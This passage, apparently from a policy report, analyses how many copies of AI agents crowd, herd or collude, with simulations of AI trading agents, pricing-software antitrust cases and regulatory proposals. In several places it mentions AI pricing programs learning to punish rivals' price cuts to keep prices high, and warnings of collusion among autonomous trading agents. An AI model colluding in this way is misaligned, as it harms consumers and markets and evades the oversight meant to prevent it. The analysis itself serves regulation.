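Software can also ration access without fixed reservations. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler that sits between a user's agents and an AI provider and pauses agents when little of the provider's rate limit remains. To keep response times near a target, it also adjusts how many agents can run at once, raising the number in small steps and cutting it proportionally, a method taken from internet congestion control. The scheduler works only for agents whose requests pass through it.

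A congestion charge leaves the decision to each agent. When the gain from adopting the behaviour is 3 − 5x, where x is the share of agents that have adopted it, agents keep adopting until the share reaches 0.6 and the gain is zero. If the operator charges each adopter 1.5, the gain becomes 1.5 − 5x and the share settles at 0.3, where the group's total gain is highest. The right charge equals the loss that one more adopter causes the others at that share, which is 5 × 0.3, or 1.5.

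| Charge | Resting share | Total gain per head, before the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

An operator who knows the curve only roughly can therefore still recover most of the gain. But each adopter at a share of 0.3 gains 1.5 and pays 1.5, so the operator collects the whole 0.45 per head. Users are better off only if the operator returns the money, for example as an equal payment to everyone, whether or not they adopt.

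A charge alone does not make copies act differently from one another. If they all see a gain of 1.5 when none has joined, and all then join, each loses 3.5. The operator can combine the charge with staggered decisions, or raise the price as places fill so that later agents stay away. Prices on a fixed timetable may only shift the crowding to another time, as a discount for off-peak charging did with electric cars in Alberta. AI providers already use rough congestion charges, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), including discounts for jobs that can wait and separate prices for reserved capacity.

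### Making harmful joint action unprofitable

When a harmful behaviour has a tipping share, the operator can raise that share or remove the reward. With a payoff of 5x − 2, the tipping share is 0.4. A charge of 1 on each adopter raises it to 0.6, and reducing the reward from 5x to 4x raises it to 0.5. If one model runs 60 per cent of the agents, a tipping share of 0.5 is still too low, because a single update to that model could push adoption past it.

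The operator can use a much smaller charge by acting early. Once every agent has adopted the behaviour, each gains 3, so a charge of 1 still leaves a gain of 2 and no agent stops. Breaking up full adoption takes a charge of more than 3. The operator can drop the charge after the share of adopters has fallen below 0.4, because adoption then loses money even without the charge.

A shopping site could make undercutting more tempting for the two kettle shops by allowing only one price change a day. A price cut would then earn an extra $400 before the rival could respond, instead of about $17. Whether that is enough depends on how long the shop expects a price war to last. The limit would also slow honest price changes, such as those made when costs change.

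These measures work on any behaviour that pays only when many adopt it, including useful behaviour. A charge on every joint action would discourage sellers from keeping prices high together, but it would also discourage hockey players from adopting helmets together. The operator therefore has to target the harmful behaviour itself.

### Kohli's simulated wealth managers

Financial agents that sell as prices fall need a different remedy. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compares several remedies in a simulation of AI agents that manage people's savings. The simulated market has 20 shares, with underlying price movements taken from American share prices between 1990 and 2022. Each agent forms a view of the shares and adjusts its client's portfolio when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves. It also runs an automatic risk check every day. Half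 the agents use a volatility target, a rule that reduces their shareholdings when prices become more volatile. Thirty per cent halve their shareholdings after the portfolio falls more than 15 per cent from a peak. The agents' trades move prices, which feed into the next risk check.

The model has three sources of correlation:

- Agents use the same market data and risk formulas.
- Many agents run on the same AI model, and different models tend to have similar views.
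- Risk rules and trading programs react automatically at the same time.

For the AI models, Kohli calculated the correlation between two agents' views as

r = (1 − h)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H].

Here h is the part of a view's variance that is specific to the client, ρ is the correlation between different models, and H is the chance that two agents use the same provider. With h at 0.4, ρ at 0.48 and H at 0.66, r is about 0.49, so the effective number of independent decision-makers in a large population, 1/r, is about 2.0. It would rise only to 3.5 if no two agents shared a provider. These figures are rough because h is an assumption, ρ comes from Ross and colleagues' small group of models, and H comes from general chatbot use, not investment.

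Kohli then measured tail liquidation, which is how large a fall the agents' own trades cause in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods, measured at the threshold of that group. In one set of runs, it was about 1.4 per cent when agents held 5 per cent of the market and 2.2 per cent when they held 15 per cent. Agents that checked and traded every day caused roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much tail liquidation as advisers that had the same views but reviewed clients monthly, on different days.

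| Remedy | Change in tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | No clear change (+0.2%) |
| Views that depend more on the client (h = 0.8) | +6% |
| Large random changes to agents' views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A participation limit | −35% |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

When the agents' total trading would exceed 20 per cent of a day's normal volume, the participation limit caps it at 10 per cent. The limit took effect on 14.6 per cent of days when used alone, but on only 0.7 per cent when combined with the other two measures. The three measures together had no measurable cost to clients, but large random changes to the views made agents trade so much that clients lost the equivalent of 2.3 per cent a year.

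Diversifying providers didn't help because agents' views mostly moved money from one share to another. The whole market fell when risk rules made many agents sell at once. In this simulation those rules don't depend on the AI model, so changing the model can't make them more varied. If the model determines how much real agents sell in a crisis, diversity might matter more.

The best remedy also depended on the risk rule. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the targets and related settings reduced tail liquidation by 65 per cent, and spreading out trades reduced it by 19 per cent. When every agent sold after a large loss, spreading out trades reduced it by 34 per cent, while varying the settings had no clear effect.

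Kohli also proposes a fragility index that a regulator could calculate without knowing individual clients' trades:

FI = 10,000 × Yσ√q / (1 − κ).

Y measures how strongly trades move prices, σ is the market's daily volatility, and q is the standard deviation of the agents' total daily buying or selling, as a fraction of normal volume. The term κ is the strength of the feedback loop, like g in the earlier example of self-reinforcing selling. If q quadruples, the index doubles.

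Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies by using the first half of each to predict tail liquidation in the second. In economies set aside for testing, the index explained 56 per cent of the variation, whereas provider concentration explained none. Removing κ made no difference to this figure, so nearly all of the index's predictive power came from volatility, price impact and the size of the agents' trades. The index uses the same kind of price formula as the simulation, which gives it an advantage it might not have in a real market.

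The 63 per cent reduction comes from one author's simulation. The reduction ranged from 59 to 70 per cent under 14 other sets of assumptions, including a different price formula, but all of them kept the risk rules separate from the AI models. The simulated agents follow fixed rules instead of running language models. The simulation also leaves out investors who might sell ahead of the agents, as some traders did in 1987, or buy when prices fall too far.

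### When different models help

Kohli's simulation also provides the best argument for diversity, but it shows that diversity limits the damage only from errors that the models don't all share. When one provider's model misread the news for five days, the agents' reaction lowered the market by 1.05 per cent if 80 per cent of them used that provider, by 0.67 per cent if 40 per cent did and by 0.19 per cent if 10 per cent did. When every provider made the same error, the market fell by more than 1.2 per cent, however evenly the agents were divided among the providers.

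Buying models from several companies helps less than it may seem, because capable models from different companies tend to resemble one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a system is. An operator should therefore measure whether the candidate models fail on the same cases before paying for several of them.

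Crowding, by contrast, depends on how many agents make the same choice, whichever models they run. Copies of one model can share a server well if their random draws are independent, while different models may all prefer the same server. Variety can even increase overload, as it did when Johnson's more sophisticated agents competed for a very scarce resource and did worse than agents that flipped coins. Variety helped Arthur's bar-goers because it made their forecasts disagree.

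Different inputs can help if they push agents in different directions. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* gives a simple explanation of why warning a minority worked. About 70 per cent of agents that received travel times chose the road that had been quieter the day before, but only 4 per cent of warned agents did. If 30 per cent receive the warning, the expected share on that road is

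0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4% = 50%.

The real groups were less balanced than this, because mixing the agents also changed how they behaved. Giving agents separate inputs doesn't always make their behaviour more varied either. In the simulated fund, private signals led the language-model investors to adopt a common rule.

If agents are imitating one another, hiding their early choices is more direct than changing models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents vote on an answer before seeing the others' votes. It also suggests varying the order in which they contribute and adding an agent that argues against the majority. But hiding everything would also block useful information. A shared record helped agents discover that a server had recovered, and warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in Vaid's networks.

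### Updates in stages

A developer can limit a shared error by giving a new version to a few users first. Kohli's results for a single faulty provider suggest how much this helps, since an error that reached 10 per cent of agents did less than a fifth of the damage of one that reached 80 per cent. The developer has to watch the results at each stage and be able to restore the old version quickly.

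Staging also prevents the jump that occurs when all copies change their behaviour together. In the two-road experiment, the researchers replaced the warning with travel times for all 50 agents on the same day. Travel times were the better message, but between 86 and 98 per cent of the agents immediately switched roads and crowded the other one. The average journey took several rounds to improve. Changing the message for a few agents at a time might have avoided this, though the researchers didn't test it.

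A slow release can also stop a useful behaviour from spreading. If the payoff is 5x − 2, where x is the share of agents that have adopted the behaviour, and the developer adds 5 percentage points of adopters each week, adopters lose money for the first seven weeks. The developer may withdraw the update before it pays. Releasing it market by market, as in a test for harmful behaviour, avoids this. Urgent security fixes are an exception because staging them leaves the remaining users exposed for longer.

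### Halts and the rush before them

A halt can break a fast feedback loop, as the five-second pause in futures trading seemed to do in May 2010. But if traders know when a halt will begin, they have a reason to act before it. At the start of 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt, or circuit breaker, that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5 per cent and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening. Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying that the halt had done more harm than good but was not the main reason for the fall.

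The thresholds were low for such a volatile market. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) calculates that they would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. It also mentions another possible cause of the fall, the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders, so the episode doesn't show how much of the selling the halt caused.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of a trading halt by comparing a model market with and without one. Investors who may soon be unable to sell become less willing to hold shares. Their selling lowers the price and makes the halt more likely, which gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) reports that American futures prices from 2013 to 2020 fit the model, since volatility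 and trading rose as the market approached the threshold for a halt. But markets are often volatile when they fall, so the model is clearer evidence of the cause than the price data.

*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related effect in a small group of shares with their own price limits. On one measure, the pull of those limits became six times as strong when the market index came within 3 per cent of a halt.

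Chen recommends setting thresholds well outside a market's normal movements and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down, instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that, in its model, a halt triggered by high volatility causes less of a rush to sell before it than one triggered by a price level. Copies of a trading agent could make the rush worse if they all calculate the same moment to sell. Kohli's simulated agents don't anticipate the participation limit, so the simulation would not show such a rush and may overstate the limit's benefit. A limit that slows trading should give agents less reason to hurry than a complete halt, because they can still sell something.

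Software services also use circuit breakers, which stop all requests to a server once too many fail. The Amazon Builders' Library warns that they are hard to test and can considerably lengthen recovery. Amazon instead gives each client a small allowance of retries and, when that runs out, lets it retry only at a fixed rate.

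## Rules, and who can enforce them

An operator can add random delays or limit retries on its own servers without anyone's permission. It usually needs a contract or a law to change how other companies' agents set prices or trade. Most laws apply to one firm or one model at a time, so they don't cover harm that many firms and models cause together when each behaves acceptably.

Suppose 40 trading firms each run an agent, and a regulator forbids any firm to trade more than 1 per cent of a market's normal daily volume in five minutes. One morning, every agent trades 0.8 per cent, so every firm obeys the rule. If the agents choose independently whether to buy or sell, their net order is typically about 5 per cent of daily volume. If they are copies and all sell, they sell a net 32 per cent.

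### Who can see and change what

Four groups could do something about this, and each has only part of the information:

| Group | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Which customers run each version of their own model | The shared policy, and when updates go out |
| Firms that deploy agents | Their own agents' instructions, data and profits | Instructions, spending limits, human approval, choice of model |
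| Platforms and exchanges | Every order, price or request they handle, but often not the model behind it | Access, fees, timing and halts |
| Public authorities | Whatever they can legally demand, often months later | Rules and orders that bind everyone in their territory |

The developer knows which model each agent runs, the platform knows what the agent did, and the deploying firm knows what it earned. Drawing a payoff curve requires all three facts, so none of these parties can do it alone. A public authority could combine the facts, but its powers may cover only one industry or one country.

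### When sharing a pricing program counts as an agreement

Competition law has the longest history of dealing with harm that firms cause together. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but they may watch one another and charge the same price. The Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group* (1993) that such unspoken coordination is not in itself unlawful. In *Twombly* (2007), it required anyone who sues over parallel conduct to allege facts that suggest an agreement. European law similarly lets firms adapt to their rivals' behaviour but forbids them from coordinating with those rivals.

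Courts can infer an agreement that nobody wrote down. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same request, and that it risked losing business if it complied alone. The Supreme Court accepted that they had in effect agreed with one another. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

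A tipping share was part of the evidence, because a firm that does something that wouldn't pay if it acted alone probably expects others to join. That inference is weaker for copies of an AI model, because one update can move them all past the tipping share without any user expecting it.

For the twelve kettle shops, American federal law would probably work like this:

| How the shops come to charge $30 | Likely result |
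|---|---|
| They agree to follow one program's prices | Illegal |
| Each gives a vendor its private sales data, knowing that rivals do the same and that the program uses all of it | A court may infer an agreement |
| Each separately buys the same program, which keeps their data apart | Usually lawful |
| Each runs a different program, and the programs learn to punish price cuts | Lawful without further evidence of an agreement |

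In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court considered something close to the third case. The suit concerned Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. On appeal, the guests who sued argued that the hotels' separate licences for the software had together raised prices, and no longer relied on an agreement among the hotels. The court rejected this argument because the licences left each hotel free to set its own prices and the software did not pass confidential information among the hotels. The decision illustrates the gap because the court examined what each contract restrained, although the guests had complained about the contracts' combined effect.

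The RealPage case is closer to the second row. In August 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, alleging that landlords gave it private data about their leases and that its software used the data to recommend rents to competing landlords. In November 2025, the department and RealPage proposed a settlement with these main terms:

- The software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent.
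- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or brought competing users' prices into line.
- A monitor appointed by the court will check that RealPage complies.

RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. The terms mostly deal with shared inputs. Landlords can still use the same software, so the model itself could still produce similar recommendations. The terms also bind only RealPage, so another vendor could build a similar product until someone sues it too.

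California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, is more general. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, even if those facts don't tend to rule out independent action.

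New York's law of October 2025 goes further but covers only home rentals. It applies to software that collects information, such as rents, from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or lease terms. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents on such recommendations can break the law even if they never communicated with one another. A company that supplies the software can also break it. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law violates free speech because it bans advice based on public information as well as private.

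At the end of 2025, the federal settlement still needed a judge's approval, and RealPage's lawsuit against New York was at an early stage. The courts may have ruled on either since then.

Neither California's nor New York's law clearly covers twelve kettle shops that each ask the same language model for a price and show it their rivals' public listings. The model might count as a common pricing algorithm in California, but there would be no conspiracy or coercion. New York's law wouldn't apply because it doesn't cover kettle sales.

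### The case for leaving parallel pricing lawful

The lawyer Donald Turner gave the classic defence of the present rule in 1962. A firm with few competitors can't sensibly ignore how they will react to its prices. If a court forbade it to consider those reactions, the firm would not know what to charge, and the court would end up setting the price. The court would also risk punishing innocent firms, since sellers with the same costs often charge the same price and raise it at the same time.

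The economist Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that a court can test a pricing program, even though it can't inspect a manager's reasons for keeping a price high. The law could then ban programs that respond to rivals in ways that sustain high prices, without specifying a correct price. A good start is the test by Calvano and colleagues, who forced one seller to cut its price and watched how the other responded.

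But it is hard to say which responses to ban. In the earlier example of two kettle shops, a shop that cuts its price from $30 to $29 gains about $17 if its rival responds within an hour. If the rival matches the cut, each shop then earns $450 a day instead of $500, which wipes out the gain in another eight hours. Matching alone is enough to discourage the cut, so a ban on harsher punishments would leave the price at $30. Banning matching as well would outlaw ordinary competition. Neither ban would affect copies that charge $30 out of habit.

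Turner's objection is therefore still strong against fining a shop for charging the same price as its rivals. It is much weaker against rules on how sellers and vendors build and test their programs, such as a ban on pooling private data, because a firm can know in advance whether it has complied. A duty to test shared programs before release would be another such rule, and it fits the evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose only when every station in a small market had apparently adopted pricing software.

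### Financial rules in force and under study

Financial regulators already have some powers of this kind. Since 2018, EU rules that Britain kept after leaving have required firms to test their trading algorithms, limit their orders and be able to cancel all open orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading. In the United States, exchanges stop all share trading if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, whatever the cause.

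Apart from the halts, most of these controls apply to each firm separately. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, stated the principle behind them in 2024. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he said, speaking for himself and not the Bank, that trading managers should answer for the harm their algorithms do, and that every algorithm needs internal stop limits and a kill switch that a person can use. The principle works when one algorithm goes wrong, but none of the 40 managers in the earlier example did anything a court could easily fault.

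In October 2025, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, but he named herding as a possible future risk, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said that if the Bank found a problem, it would tend to raise it with the firms first and then with regulators. That process may be fast enough to address a gradual increase in the use of one model, but it is too slow for a crash that lasts minutes.

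Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that she cited scenario analysis and simulations, including tests for herding.

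In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) described what the Bank was studying. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same trigger could then make a market panic worse. She argued that regulators therefore have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

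The Bank is running the simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. The researchers will compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. According to a BIS summary, they also plan to test the effects of stress and of possible interventions. They have not yet published results. The findings would be most useful for rule-making if the researchers varied the share of managers running the same model and recorded the managers' losses as well as their trades.

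Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. The crowded payoff curve 3 − 5x is a reason to doubt that firms would do this voluntarily. Agents that counted the losses they cause others would stop joining at a share of 0.3, even though one more adopter would still gain 1.5. Each firm would profit by removing the instruction from its own agent, so a regulator would have to require the instruction of every firm and check that the agents obeyed it.

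Her third subject was a safeguard that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Existing halts stop everyone. A halt for AI agents alone might do less damage, but the exchange would have to know which orders came from them. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank's staff blog, lists measures that could help with the equivalent problem in payments, including compulsory registration of accounts that agents control, caps on how much those accounts can move, and powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. Any halt with a known threshold could still cause a rush to trade before it takes effect.

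Hall sounded more worried in November 2026 than in his evidence to Parliament a year earlier. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that he warned of collusion among autonomous trading agents, larger price swings and a threat to the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Colluding agents gain by acting together, whereas agents that all sell in a panic may all lose, so a rule written for one problem could easily fail to cover the other.

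Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and the dynamics among many agents. It also warned that shared technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together. But the committee thought agents were still used only to a limited extent in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

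The same article gives figures from an October 2026 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's market regulator. About 80 per cent of firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions. Another 22 per cent used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. Because these are percentages of firms rather than of trades, they can't show whether agents account for enough of any market to pass a tipping share.

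Internationally, the Financial Stability Board began a consultation in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter reports 12 practices, covering management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. A bank can do all of these well and still sell at the same time as every other bank. The Board also cannot make its recommendations law, so they bind firms only where national authorities adopt them.

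| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing, order limits and kill switches at each trading firm | In force in the EU and Britain |
| Trading halts that apply whatever the cause | In force on major exchanges |
| The Financial Stability Board's practices | Guidance, on which it consulted in June 2026 |
| Simulations of herding among language-model agents | Under way, with no published results |
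| Public goals in agents' objectives | Under study |
| Market-wide halts designed for faulty AI models | Under study |

The Bank could also test the whole system at once through its system-wide exploratory scenario, in which it asks many firms how they would react to a shock, then examines how those reactions would affect one another. Turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next exercise, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), but the Bank had made no decision by October. To capture agents that copy or anticipate one another, such an exercise would need several rounds. It would also have to run the agents themselves, because a firm's manager may not be able to predict what its agent would do.

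### What the European Union's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to addressing the problem than most laws, because it places duties on the developers of widely used models. It defines systemic risk as a risk that arises from the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market because of their reach or the harm they could do, and can spread at scale. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can consider how many users a model has when deciding whether it belongs in this group, and presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model.

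That number is a poor substitute for an adoption share. Ten thousand shops are a tiny part of European retail, while a few dozen firms could make up most of a specialised market. A model could therefore pass the test without dominating any market, and a model that dominates a small market could fail it.

The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply. Developers who follow it must always examine the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, and should consider collusion or failed coordination with other AI systems as possible sources. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should test many copies of its model together, but the code doesn't require tests at different adoption shares,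 and each developer assesses only its own models. If two companies' models are each harmless at their present share but sell at the same time in a crisis, both assessments might miss the problem.

The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses also leave gaps. They cover systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so they apply to some of the shared rankings that can shut a person out everywhere. Systems that set ordinary retail prices or trade shares fall outside them. Even for the uses they cover, most duties, such as those on data quality and human oversight, concern the individual system.

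From August 2026, however, the Act lets the Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. These powers are useful because few other authorities can order a change to the policy that all the copies share.

### What a workable duty would say

A duty aimed at combined effects should apply once a model reaches a set share of a particular market. A regulator might apply it to any model that runs more than 10 per cent of the agents in a market where joint action could do serious harm. That threshold is a starting point, and the regulator should lower it if tests find tipping points at smaller shares.

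The developer should run the tests, because it can change the shared policy and try an update before release. It should test a lone adopter, several shares up to the model's present one, and the largest share that could plausibly act together, which may be well above the model's own. Suppose one company's model runs 30 per cent of the agents in a market, another's runs 25 per cent, and both respond to the same news by trying a behaviour with the payoff 5x − 2, where x is the share of agents that adopt it. If each developer tested only at its own model's share, it would correctly report a loss, 0.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second. But together the models reach 55 per cent, and the payoff is a gain of 0.75.

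Someone therefore has to tell each developer which share to test. A platform could calculate it if every agent declared its model and version. If agents work across several platforms, a public authority would have to calculate it. The authority should give developers only the combined figure, because exchanging detailed data between competitors can itself harm competition.

The reporting could follow what each group already knows:

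1. Developers report the test results and the date of any update that changes how the model responds to prices, news or other agents.
2. Deploying firms declare the model, its main data feeds and how much it can do without approval. They keep records of profits and losses that an authority can demand after an alarm.
3. Platforms report how often agents act together, and release risky updates one market at a time where they control the release.
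4. The authority combines the reports and repeats some of the developers' tests itself, because a developer has an obvious interest in a reassuring result.

The power to order a change should depend on how fast the harm develops. An exchange or server operator has to be able to slow or stop agents within seconds, under rules the authority approved beforehand. For harm that builds over days, the authority should be able to order a developer to restore an earlier version or stagger an update. Restoring the old version for every user at once could cause a new jump, so the order should normally set a schedule. Changes to a whole market's rules, such as how often shops may change prices, can wait for consultation.

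Firms will object that such a system is expensive and gives regulators access to trade secrets. Requiring it only where a large share of a sensitive market is involved would partly address this objection. A firm might also treat a passed test as permission to keep prices high, so passing should count as evidence of care but should not protect a firm that joins an actual agreement.

The duty would be hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Their developers often can't tell who uses them and can't recall copies already in use. A developer could still test such a model before releasing it, but any order issued after release would have to go to the firms that run copies of the model or the platforms where those copies trade.
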